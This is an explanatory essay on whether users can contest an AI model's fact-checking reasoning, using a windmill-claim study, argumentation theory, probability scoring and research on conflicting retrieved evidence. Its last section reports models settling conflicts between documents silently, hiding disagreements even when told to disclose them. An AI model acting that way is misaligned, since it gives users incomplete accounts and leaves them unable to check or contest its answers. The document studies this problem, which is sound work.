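# Can users meaningfully contest an AI model's reasoning when its evidence is uncertain?

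## What does it mean to contest a model's reasoning, and how can its evidence be uncertain?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many factual questions by retrieving documents and giving reasons that cite them. The documents may conflict, cover only part of the question, or come from sources of unknown reliability. Contesting such an answer means objecting to it or to the reasoning given for it. Research on contesting AI developed around decisions about people, such as loan refusals. Disputes over how a model has interpreted its sources are a newer subject, and fact-checking is a convenient place to study them.

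### The windmill case

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to assess with the help of an AI system. Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and for each claim they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. One claim was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without ever repaying the energy invested in building it. The AI, a mid-sized model called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, labelled this claim "false" with 31% certainty, and the researchers counted "false" as the correct verdict.

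Participants could open two evidence documents with on-screen buttons. The documents were shown without the names of their sources, and participants were instructed to assume that both were reasonably reliable. Evidence 1 consists of extracts from Putterman's (2019) article for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy*, about a meme that attributes the windmill sentence to the Canadian professor Thomas Homer-Dixon. Putterman writes that the meme leaves out large parts of the original passage, where a poorly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but one at a good site could do so in three years or less. Evidence 2 is the one-sentence verdict from Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy that is used*, according to which analyses do not show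 the energy used to make turbines to be greater than the electricity they produce over their working lives.

One group of participants also saw an uncertainty explanation, a text about which parts of the evidence raise or lower the model's certainty. For the windmill it made three points:

1. The headline of Evidence 1, a denial that a professor said this about windmills, contradicts the claim. This raises the certainty that the claim is false.
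2. A fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", agrees with the claim. This lowers the certainty.
3. The words "expended to" in Evidence 1 match "invested in building" in the claim. This lowers the certainty too.

Much of this is open to objection. The full headline counts against the claim, but the same headline counts for it once the denial is removed. None of the points addresses the difference between good and bad sites, which the verdict seems to depend on, and none mentions Evidence 2. A different group saw a verdict explanation, a text supporting the verdict, which did cite the passage about good sites.

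### Checking and contesting

The *verdict* is the answer the model gives, "false" in this case. The *evidence* is the documents, data or passages on which the answer supposedly rests, and the *explanation* is the text given to the user about why the model gave its verdict or how sure it is. A participant who opens Evidence 1 to see what the headline was about is *checking*, because she is looking for the grounds of the answer without proposing a different one. She has an *objection* once she can state a reason to think that the verdict, or a step towards it, is wrong or unsupported, and *contesting* means raising that objection.

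A user can contest the model's reasoning without contesting its answer. The headline in point 1 is about who said the sentence, and the sentence isn't false just because a particular professor never said it. Someone who believes that windmills generate many times the energy it takes to build them can still reject that step. A user may also accept everything in Evidence 1 about good and bad sites but reject the verdict, because the claim contains the word "could" and a badly placed windmill could generate less energy than it took to build. This distinction matters to anyone who publishes an assessment with reasons, since readers will hold them to the reasons as well as the rating.

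Few writers have said how strong an objection has to be. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which is about people facing algorithmic decisions, proposes that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. The evidence does not have to concern the model's internal logic. This fairly low bar also suits cases where the evidence is uncertain, because neither side may be able to prove its case. In the windmill example, a user could call for a review by pointing out that a headline about authorship cannot settle a question about energy, without having to show that the claim is true.

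### From appeals against decisions to arguments with a model

Earlier work framed contestability as a way to protect people affected by a system's decisions, which explains some of the gaps in the research. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) traces part of the idea to a 2017 project by Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a system to evaluate psychotherapists' work. The therapists both used the system and were assessed by it, and the designers wanted them to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which called for an efficient process for people to challenge algorithms that affect them. European data protection law already included a right to contest certain automated decisions. Lyons and her colleagues analysed 65 public submissions on the Australian proposal. The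 respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as appeals against human decisions.

This way of thinking is still common. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) opens with loan applicants, job applicants and students accused of cheating. A person who asks a model whether a claim is true is in a different position, because nobody has decided anything about her and she can ignore the answer. But she risks believing something false or putting her name to a false assessment. Work that starts from her problem is recent. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) devised the method behind the windmill's uncertainty explanation because a number or a hedge alone does not show a user which pieces of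 evidence conflict, so she cannot resolve the disagreement.

A good explanation helps her contest a model's reasoning, but it isn't enough. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the public sector, reports interviews in which understanding a system and being able to challenge it emerged as separate aims. A meaningful challenge requires three things.

To contest a model's reasoning, a user has to be able to see the grounds for it. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) write in *Fair and Responsible AI* that a person needs enough information to understand a decision, decide whether to contest it, and support the challenge if she does. Someone who saw only "false, 31%" and had no documents to open could dislike the verdict but would have few grounds for contesting it.

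The user also has to be able to tell good grounds from bad. The ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones is called discrimination. It differs from general suspicion, because a user who rejects everything will catch all of the model's errors but also reject all of its right answers.

Finally, the response has to depend on the merits of the objection. Lyons and her co-authors describe an earlier survey in which social media users who appealed against the removal of their posts complained that they got no reply. A chatbot does reply, but it may repeat itself when the objection is good or give way when it is poor. The windmill experiment provides no evidence on this condition, because participants who chose more research could tick "The AI is incorrect" but got no answer.

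### How evidence can be uncertain

Evidence can fail to settle a question in several ways, and the materials of the same experiment supply examples of each.

- Sources conflict. In a worked example in the model's instructions, one passage credits a remark about pessimists and optimists to Winston Churchill and another credits it to a Rev. F. W. Cole.
- There are too few sources. One claim describes Lagan Valley as among the least wooded parts of Northern Ireland, particularly for ancient woodland. Neither document contains a figure for ancient woodland.
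- Nobody knows how reliable the sources are. A passage about microplastics gives a count of 11.6 billion particles from one tea bag, on the authority of unnamed studies. The company that wrote the passage sells plastic-free tea bags.
- The claim itself has several readings.

The windmill sentence belongs under the last heading. It comes from a chapter by the earth scientist David Hughes in a 2009 book that Homer-Dixon co-edited. Homer-Dixon (2018), in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is 'Idiot Power'*, reprints the passage with the missing words restored. Hughes asks how long a windmill must run before it has produced more energy than it took to build, answers that this depends on the site, and only then writes that a windmill could spin until it falls apart. In context, the sentence means that a badly sited windmill may never produce as much energy as it took to build. Homer-Dixon calls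 that trivial, since nobody would have reason to build there. Alone on a poster, the sentence suggests that no windmill ever does, which is far from true. One scientist consulted by Science Feedback says the average wind farm studied produces about 20 times the energy that went into making it, and another puts the energy payback time at three to six months.

Professional fact-checkers noticed both readings. Snopes points out that Hughes wrote that some windmills, not all, might fail to recoup their energy. Full Fact's verdict in *Overblown* (2019) is that the claim is incorrect, though it could in theory hold for turbines in poor locations. More data on turbines would not help to choose between the readings, because the choice depends on deciding what the sentence means.

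### Careful readers disagree too

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such cases can trouble careful people as well as machines and hurried users. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from real search queries, had crowdworkers rewrite them as claims, and asked annotators whether Wikipedia passages supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. The annotators had passed a quiz, and the researchers reviewed each annotator's first 100 tasks and sampled their later work. Annotators departed from the guidelines in 3.2% of the reviewed tasks.

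Annotators still agreed only moderately on whole passages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.488. Among passages with at least five judgements, alpha was 0.553 where no annotator had flagged doubt and 0.206 where at least one had. On 21.6% of the flagged passages, some annotators chose "supports" and others chose "refutes". A single verdict for each flagged passage would have matched 66.9% of the judgements and discarded the rest.

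Seven annotators disagreed about whether a passage supported the claim that Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK. According to the passage, the coins are the same weight, size and metal as British coins and occasionally turn up in circulation there. One annotator saw support, two saw refutation and four saw neither. The answer depends largely on whether "can" means that a shopkeeper might take the coin or that the law permits it. Another claim was that you cannot have a skunk as a pet, and it was paired with a passage stating that in Britain you legally can. Five of seven annotators took this as refutation, although the claim doesn't mention Britain.

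Annotators who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. In the 15,814 cases that allowed a comparison, agreement on which sentences counted as evidence was 0.264 among all annotators of a passage and 0.565 among those who shared a verdict. So people who dispute the answer often also disagree about which sentences matter, and a user cannot take part in that dispute if the explanation shows only the sentences that support one side.

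Glockner and colleagues treat every annotation as a valid perspective, which is generous. In a sample of 384 items, features such as vague words and unstated conditions, along with a few controls such as length and negation, accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement. Plain mistakes may explain some of the rest. The researchers collected the extra judgements only where one of the first two annotators had seen support or refutation, so the figures do not measure how common ambiguity is among claims in general. But the split over the Gibraltar coins does not look like carelessness, and a user who disagrees with a model about a similar claim may have an equally good case.

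### Doubt about the evidence, the answer and the explanation

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so further information can reduce it. For example, learning where a windmill stands would reduce doubt about whether it will pay for itself. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, so no further information can remove it. How hard the wind will blow at that site next year is uncertain in this way.

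Those two terms describe why someone is unsure, but not what they are unsure about. They may doubt the evidence, the model's answer, or the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the answer, and these are easy to confuse. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers using a similar division, with the user's own uncertainty as an additional category. In practice, users meet all these sources of uncertainty on one screen, but the review found that researchers had mostly studied each on its own.

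The windmill's 31% concerns the model's answer. To get such scores, Warren and her co-authors took the probabilities that the model assigned to "true", "false" and "not enough information" and computed their entropy,

u = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when the three share it equally. They give no rule for turning this into a percentage. The 31% is probably not the probability of "false", because the likeliest of three labels must have at least a third. Yet the instructions told participants that the score showed how confident the system was that its prediction was correct. Someone who took that at face value would conclude that the system thought its own verdict more likely wrong than right.

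A high score also does not mean that the documents support the verdict. The model labelled the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics "true" with 73% certainty, although Evidence 1 contains the words "not all tea bags". It labelled the claim that a scone can equal a third of a person's recommended daily calories "true" with only 35% certainty, although a calculation in Evidence 2 confirms this for the largest scone in a survey.

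These two explanations also raise the question of faithfulness, because the points in each conflict with its score. The tea bag explanation gives three reasons for lower certainty but has a high score, and the scone explanation gives three reasons for higher certainty but has a low one. Something else must have moved the scores, or the points misdescribe what did. The researchers had also lightly edited some of the texts to even out their length and structure. Förster and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in model can reproduce another model's outputs without capturing its reasoning, and the same caution applies to a prose explanation that happens to fit the verdict. A user with both documents open can argue that the tea bag passage refutes the claim and that 73% is far too high, but she can't tell from reading the listed points whether they had anything to do with the model's answer.

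## What can a person object to when the evidence does not settle the answer?

A user who doesn't know whether a claim is true may still see that the reasons given for a verdict on it are bad. Whether this gives her an objection or only a complaint depends on how reasons support conclusions, which philosophers have worked out in some detail.

### Objecting to the conclusion or to the step

Much everyday reasoning is *defeasible*, which means that the reasons are good but new information can oblige someone to give up the conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and so has reason to think that all swans are white. An ornithologist then tells her that some are not. He could be mistaken, but his word is a reason to believe that her conclusion is false. Pollock calls such a reason a *rebutting* defeater.

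Now Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She still believes that Herbert made the claim, and Simon has given her no evidence about the colour of swans, but she can no longer infer that the claim is true from the fact that Herbert made it. Pollock calls Simon's remark an *undercutting* defeater because it undermines this inference without showing that the conclusion is false, since even an incompetent Herbert "might have accidentally gotten it right".

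Simon can make this objection without knowing anything about birds, but he needs to know something about Herbert. Similarly, a user can undercut a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer if she knows something about the document, its wording, or the rule that is supposed to connect it to the verdict.

The distinction also determines what counts as a reply. More sightings of white swans would bear on whether Herbert is right, but only a defence of Herbert could answer Simon's charge. If a chatbot responds to an undercutting objection by listing more evidence, it may strengthen its verdict, but the disputed step remains as weak as before.

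Pollock also describes a stand-off in which two reliable people, Jones and Smith, walk into a windowless room. Jones reports that it is raining, and Smith reports that it isn't. Pollock writes that, without other evidence, the people inside should form no belief about the weather. So if a model's answer is that it is raining, based on Jones's report, a user can object without claiming that Smith is right.

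### The misread quotation

Anyone can undercut one step in the windmill explanation. Its second point lists the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim, but Putterman quotes them in her headline, which begins with "No", to correct them. Matching words are often a sign that a passage supports a claim, but not when the writer is repeating someone else's words to deny them. A reader can make this objection from the headline alone, without knowing anything about wind power.

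Her objection strengthens the case for the verdict she is questioning. If the quotation doesn't support the claim, there is one less reason to doubt "false", and the certainty should go up. The objection to the first point, that the headline is only about authorship, should instead bring the certainty down. A careful reader could raise both objections without favoring either verdict. Warren and colleagues offered two choices, using the prediction or doing more research, and neither would record what she had found.

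### Six things to dispute

Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) models argument on a court case. Someone who makes a claim can expect two challenges. A challenger who asks "What have you got to go on?" wants the facts behind the claim, which Toulmin calls the *data*. A challenger who asks "How do you get there?" wants the *warrant*, the general rule that permits the step from those facts to the claim. For example, the datum behind the claim that Harry is a British subject is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. People state their data but usually leave their warrants unstated.

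Toulmin adds a *qualifier*, such as "presumably", to show how firmly the data support the claim, and *conditions of rebuttal*, the circumstances in which the rule would not apply. For example, Harry's parents might both have been foreigners. A challenger may also dispute the facts themselves, which the two sides then have to settle before returning to the main argument.

With one addition, Toulmin's layout gives six things a person can object to. It covers one argument at a time, so weighing one argument against another needs its own row.

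| What the user disputes | Place in Toulmin's layout | An objection in the windmill case |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Data | Who wrote this, and how would they know? |
| The reading of it | Data | The writer quotes "never generate" to correct it. |
| The inference | Warrant | Who said a sentence doesn't settle whether it is true. |
| The weighing | None | "Expended" resembling "invested" should count for almost nothing. |
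| What is missing | Conditions of rebuttal | The explanation omits the difference between good and bad sites. |
| The strength of the conclusion | Qualifier | The documents refute "no windmill ever does", which is a stronger claim than "a windmill could fail to". |

*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on structured arguments, uses a third term beside Pollock's two, *undermine*, which means to attack one of an argument's premises. A user can undermine several explanations in the windmill study with only the documents and no knowledge of the subject. The explanation about tea bags quotes Evidence 1 as giving a plastic content of 10–30%, but the document gives 20–30%. Another explanation concerns the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. It attributes two sentences from Evidence 2 to Evidence 1, then raises the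 doubt that they may be about the 2022 World Cup. Evidence 1 is about the World Cup, so the misattribution may well have caused the doubt.

An objection to a source can undermine a premise or undercut an inference, depending on how the argument is written. Simon's remark undermines the premise "some swans are not white". If the premise is instead "Herbert says that some swans are not white", the remark does not dispute the premise but undercuts the inference from it. Pollock uses this longer form, which is better for a model that cites documents because its evidence is always a statement in a document.

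Warrants are harder to dispute because the user has to supply them first. The model labelled the claim about Lagan Valley's scarce woodland "false" with 78% certainty, a verdict the researchers counted as wrong. Its explanation was that the valley is officially an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, "very scenic and peaceful", which suggests green spaces "rather than a sparsely wooded landscape". The missing warrant would be that beautiful places have plenty of trees, which few people would accept once they saw it written down. According to Evidence 2, woodland covers 3.7% of the Lisburn and Castlereagh council area, the lowest share in Northern Ireland, and the claim is backed by evidence.

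A person can object to a decision without disputing any particular step in the reasoning. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König name three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. Two of them, wrong information about the person and overlooked evidence, correspond to rows in the table. The third is disagreement among models that there is equal reason to trust. Suppose that a bank could have trained 100 such models by the same procedure, and that 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her. Whichever decision is correct, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting it wrong. Their proof concerns trained classifiers whose input data are correct, so it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. Still, a user who gives the same documents to several comparable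 models and gets different verdicts has a reason to doubt any one of them.

### Why a percentage gives so little to object to

In Toulmin's example, "presumably" stands for particular circumstances that nobody has ruled out, such as Harry having foreign parents. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* says that a qualifier should reflect substantial rebuttals like this rather than vaguely soften the claim. A bare "75%" doesn't identify any rebuttals, so a user who feels that it is too high cannot tell which of the things she knows would change it.

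Bayes' rule shows how much a single number can hide. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. In a hypothetical example that starts from even odds, a single supporting report with a ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A different file, with two supporting reports that each have a ratio of 3 and one opposing report with a ratio of 1/3, also gives odds of 3 to 1 (3 × 3 × 1/3), or 75%.

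Suppose the user knows that whenever two reports support this claim, both have copied the same press release. In the file with three reports, the two supporting reports should then count once, so the odds become 3 × 1/3 = 1 and the probability drops from 75% to 50%. Her knowledge doesn't change the probability for the file with a single report. If the model displays only "75%", she cannot tell which file she is looking at or whether she has an objection.

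This kind of copying is common enough to matter. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites an analysis in which more than 80% of the climate-change-denial blogs studied relied on one self-described polar bear expert who had done no relevant research.

The user's discovery is an undercutting objection, which weakens the support for the claim but gives her no reason to think the claim is false. It can therefore lower her confidence only to 50%, the same level as when there is one report on each side. This puts her in the same position as the people listening to Jones and Smith, and the fitting verdict would be "not enough information", a label the model could have chosen in the windmill study.

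The percentage leaves out what Keynes called *weight*, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is altogether. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise on probability, he distinguishes weight from the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the *balance* of favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on a more substantial basis. The two files have the same balance, but the file with three reports appears to have more weight.

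A list of the reports and where each got its information would serve the user better than a second number for the weight of the evidence. Keynes was unsure how important weight was, and he thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. In the example, the user's discovery undermines the file with more reports. A high figure for that file's weight might reassure her about the very evidence she had reason to question.

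### Scoring an objection when nobody knows the truth

If the evidence leaves a question open, it is not obvious what a successful objection would achieve. Freiesleben and his co-authors distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can be wrong about the truth, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. It can also be unjustified by the available information, given the risk the bank has chosen to accept. Lending to a young applicant with a high salary and few debts may be justified by that information even if she later loses her job and defaults.

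An objection can correct a misjudgement about what the evidence warrants even when nobody can settle the truth. Measuring the benefit takes a score that responds to confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. As an illustration, suppose that the evidence warrants 60% but the model states 90%, and that a user's objection brings it down to 60%. The expected scores before and after are

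0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The objection has removed 0.09, the square of the gap between 90% and 60%. The other 0.24 remains because the question is still open, and only further evidence could reduce it.

A count of right and wrong verdicts would miss this improvement. The model's verdict is "true" both before and after the objection, and it is right six times in ten either way. In those six cases, an observer who later learned the truth might say that the user had argued against a correct answer. A different user who pressed the model until it switched to "false" would have made the answer worse, but four times in ten he would appear to have been right. Research that records only whether people end up with the right verdict is therefore likely to undervalue objections to overconfidence.

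It is hard to know that the evidence warrants 60%. A researcher can check whether answers given at 60% are right about 60% of the time across many claims, but cannot do this for a single claim. Panels of careful annotators, like those who split over the Gibraltar coins, are a partial substitute, although the share of people who read a passage as supporting a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. When the dispute is over what the words mean, as with the windmill sentence, no later event will provide the outcome needed to calculate a Brier score.

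### Can ordinary users do this?

Undercutting also requires knowledge, and for some of the six targets laypeople often don't have it. In the windmill case, Evidence 2 refers to analyses of the energy used in making turbines. Whether those analyses counted the right things is a question about a warrant, and Toulmin observes that the warrants people are prepared to use vary from field to field. A reader without training can't judge this one, but she is much better placed to see that a quotation is wrong, that a document isn't mentioned, or that a headline is about something else.

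Raising a relevant objection is not in itself an advanced skill. *Young Children's Ability to Produce Valid and Relevant Counter-Arguments* (Köymen, O'Madagain and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which pairs of children had to choose the box containing what a girl needed to go to school in the rain, or what a hungry bear could eat. One child might propose a box because it held an umbrella, when the researchers had privately told the other child that the umbrella was broken. Of 23 five-year-olds told such a fact, 18 raised the objection, as did 4 of 16 three-year-olds. When the partner proposed a box of boots or apples instead, only 2 of the 23 five-year-olds objected that the boots had polka dots or that the apples were sliced, so they were not simply repeating whatever they had heard. The children also knew what was in the other box, so they had a better answer as well as an objection.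 Still, the result suggests that people who fail to object often lack a relevant fact rather than the ability to use one.

However, adults who can see that several reports share a source do not always take it into account. Yousif and his co-authors tested a case much like the copied press release. They gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A control group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the four-expert group's confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher than the control group's, and the one-expert group's was 13 points higher. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant.

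The participants had noticed the repetition. They were good at picking the cited experts from a list, and the result was the same among those who did so perfectly. They might reasonably have assumed that each of the four journalists had vetted the expert, so the researchers repeated the experiment with essays on a Swedish tax policy by students who could not have checked anything. The increases were 12 and 11 points. Asking people to identify the sources just before they gave their ratings also made little difference.

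This is strong evidence that showing users a list of sources will not be enough. A later study was more encouraging. The University of New South Wales article *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that people recognise a true consensus better when someone explains where the information comes from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. If a model cites four articles that all repeat one expert's forecast, it would need to tell the user that and explain what the forecast was based on.

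The other worry is that users may object too readily. Every piece of evidence has some weakness, so a person who wants to dismiss a conclusion can nearly always find a flaw to cite. Toulmin pointed out that someone who accepts no warrants in a field makes it impossible to assess any argument there. Freiesleben and his co-authors reach a similar point from the technical side. When an explanation of a model's behaviour conflicts with a sound intuition, such as that asking for a larger loan should not improve one's chances of approval, the conflict shows that the model errs somewhere among similar cases. Most models do, so if such an error were enough to overturn a decision, hardly any decision would stand.

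Selective objections are harder to deal with than blanket ones, because each may be valid. *Motivated reasoning* is psychologists' term for judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. If the two supporting reports and one opposing report in the file were instead independent, but each had a flaw serious enough to justify ignoring it, a user who examined all three would return to 50%. A user who dislikes the claim and examines only the two supporting reports would end up at 25%, even though all her objections are correct.

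The windmill explanation also leaves room for selective objections. Someone who dislikes wind farms has a reason to point out that a headline about authorship proves nothing about energy, because this weakens the case for "false". She has no such reason to mention that the model misread the quotation, because correcting that mistake would strengthen the case. A reviewer who judged her one objection on its merits would have to uphold it, and would notice any bias only by looking at what she had left unchallenged.

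## Do models disclose conflicting evidence or settle it silently?

A user can't object to how a model weighed conflicting evidence without knowing that the evidence conflicted. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, asked a small language model when the first Pokémon game came out and gave it two documents, one with the date 1996 and the other with 1989. They instructed it to describe any disagreement between the documents before answering. The model answered 1989, which is wrong, and didn't mention 1996. This is an example of *silent resolution*, which means choosing one side of conflicting evidence, or one reading of it, without telling the user.

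### Where a conflict gets lost

Most chatbots that search the web use *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system fetches web documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. A conflict between sources can be lost at any of these steps.

If a model's search returns documents on only one side, the model has no conflicting evidence to disclose. People who use an ordinary search engine run the same risk, but they can open another result when the first looks doubtful. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a single synthesised answer removes that option.

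The system then shortens the documents, which can hide a conflict or create one. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) found that Google's snippets for the query "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the first car releases. The researchers therefore downloaded whole pages, divided them into overlapping passages of a few hundred words, and kept the passages that scored as most similar to the query. Even then, a sentence that resembles the question may be far from the one that qualifies it, and the windmill meme lost its qualification in a similar way.

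A model may also have learned an answer in training that conflicts with the documents it retrieves, and it doesn't reliably keep that answer when it is correct. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark, ClashEval, in which models gave up correct prior knowledge for incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time.

Assefa and Cho studied how a small model, Qwen 0.8B, chooses between two conflicting documents. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations behind answers taken from Document 1, did the same for Document 2, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction. At layer 13, the position along this direction separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly in new cases (0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and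 1 is perfect). Shifting the activations one way along this direction raised the share of answers taken from Document 2 from 51.5% to 74.7%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 32.2%.

Disclosing the conflict seemed to depend on a different signal from choosing a side. The best signal for disclosure was at layer 17, before the response began, while the signal for the chosen side was clearest as the model wrote its answer. When prompted to disclose the conflict, the model did so in 35.3% of 1,500 responses. The researchers then pushed the activations towards disclosure and away from one-sided answers in 109 cases where this prompt had failed, and the model acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them. They tested this intervention only on Qwen 0.8B, which is far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots. Still, a model that can register a disagreement won't necessarily report it.

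*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap in several models whose instructions called for two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether they could satisfy both, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When they carried out a task under the same instructions, they acknowledged the conflict in 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and acknowledged nothing in the remaining 42%. These percentages may not carry over to conflicting documents, because instructions are not evidence, but an inability to recognise the conflict cannot explain a gap this large.

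Some systems settle conflicts without disclosing them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how agents, which act by calling software tools, behaved when their memory of a user's preferences conflicted with their written instructions for a task. In 876 of the 887 runs where a model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, the tool call was the entire output, so a user would have to infer the conflict from the result.

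### Do models give more weight to better sources?

Silent resolution would do less harm if models were good at telling which side deserved to win. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this against three axioms:

1. *Source discernment*: a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
2. *Truth discernment*: it should change its answer more when the new claim would bring it closer to the truth than when it would not.
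3. *Correct defence*: if its first answer is right, it should keep that answer when a source contradicts it.

The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a certain figure and asked for its updated answer. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and the site was one of 132 with known reliability ratings. The first two scores in the table are correlations from −1 to 1, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The third is the share of correct first answers that the model kept when it was given a wrong figure.

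| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
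| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 0.54 |

All the models were close to chance on source discernment. Among trials with the same question and the same size of error, they made the larger change for the more reliable source 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though neither had much. GPT-5 did best on the other two measures but was hardly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at favouring reliable sources. It was the newest model tested, dating from August 2025, so current models may do better, but the results in the table give no reason to assume that newer models automatically improve on this measure.

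The models had some knowledge of how reliable the sources were but barely used it without a prompt. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each source before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference ratings, and the size of the change correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating. The researchers also repeated the test on two models with the claim presented as a search result, because a sensible model might discount "this site said so" as hearsay whatever the site. The scores were similar.

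The other two axioms are more questionable as standards because they measure a model's behaviour against the truth, which it may have no means of knowing. Suppose a model guesses a correct figure by luck and is then given a different figure from an excellent source. It has good reason to change its answer, but doing so would lower its score for correct defence. The distinction Freiesleben et al. draw between a wrong decision and an unjustified one applies here. Of the three axioms, only source discernment tests whether a model makes justified use of the evidence it has.

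Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 American chatbot users about the axioms, in a preregistered study with quotas that matched the US population by age and sex. Each participant read an axiom and an example, then rated their agreement from 1 to 9. Mean agreement was 7.9 for truth discernment, 7.6 for correct defence and 8.1 for source discernment. The source discernment figure covers only the 144 people in a second wave, which the researchers ran because the example in the first wave was worded inconsistently. Most participants said they would trust a chatbot less if it violated these axioms.

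The principle that a chatbot should keep a correct answer is hard to disagree with, so the high ratings are unsurprising. Participants also rated how a chatbot should change its own answer, but not whether it should tell them that a source disagreed. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour reliable sources might be happy for it to do so without comment, or might want to hear about every source it discounted.

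### What happens when the documents disagree

Conflicts among retrieved documents are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found contradictory evidence in the search results for a quarter of factual questions, even unambiguous ones. The paper's method splits a model's text into single claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

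Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and had them write a three-paragraph report on each. On average, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports were conflicted, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers added detailed rules, including to attribute information and note conflicts explicitly, the shares were 50%, 51% and 56%, respectively.

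The method may split a fair account of a disagreement, such as "A reports X, but B reports Y", into two claims and count both against the report. The models may therefore have hidden the conflict in fewer than half of their claims. More careful attribution could also leave the score unchanged or make it worse, which may be why the detailed rules seemed to achieve so little. Liu and colleagues call these results suggestive rather than conclusive.

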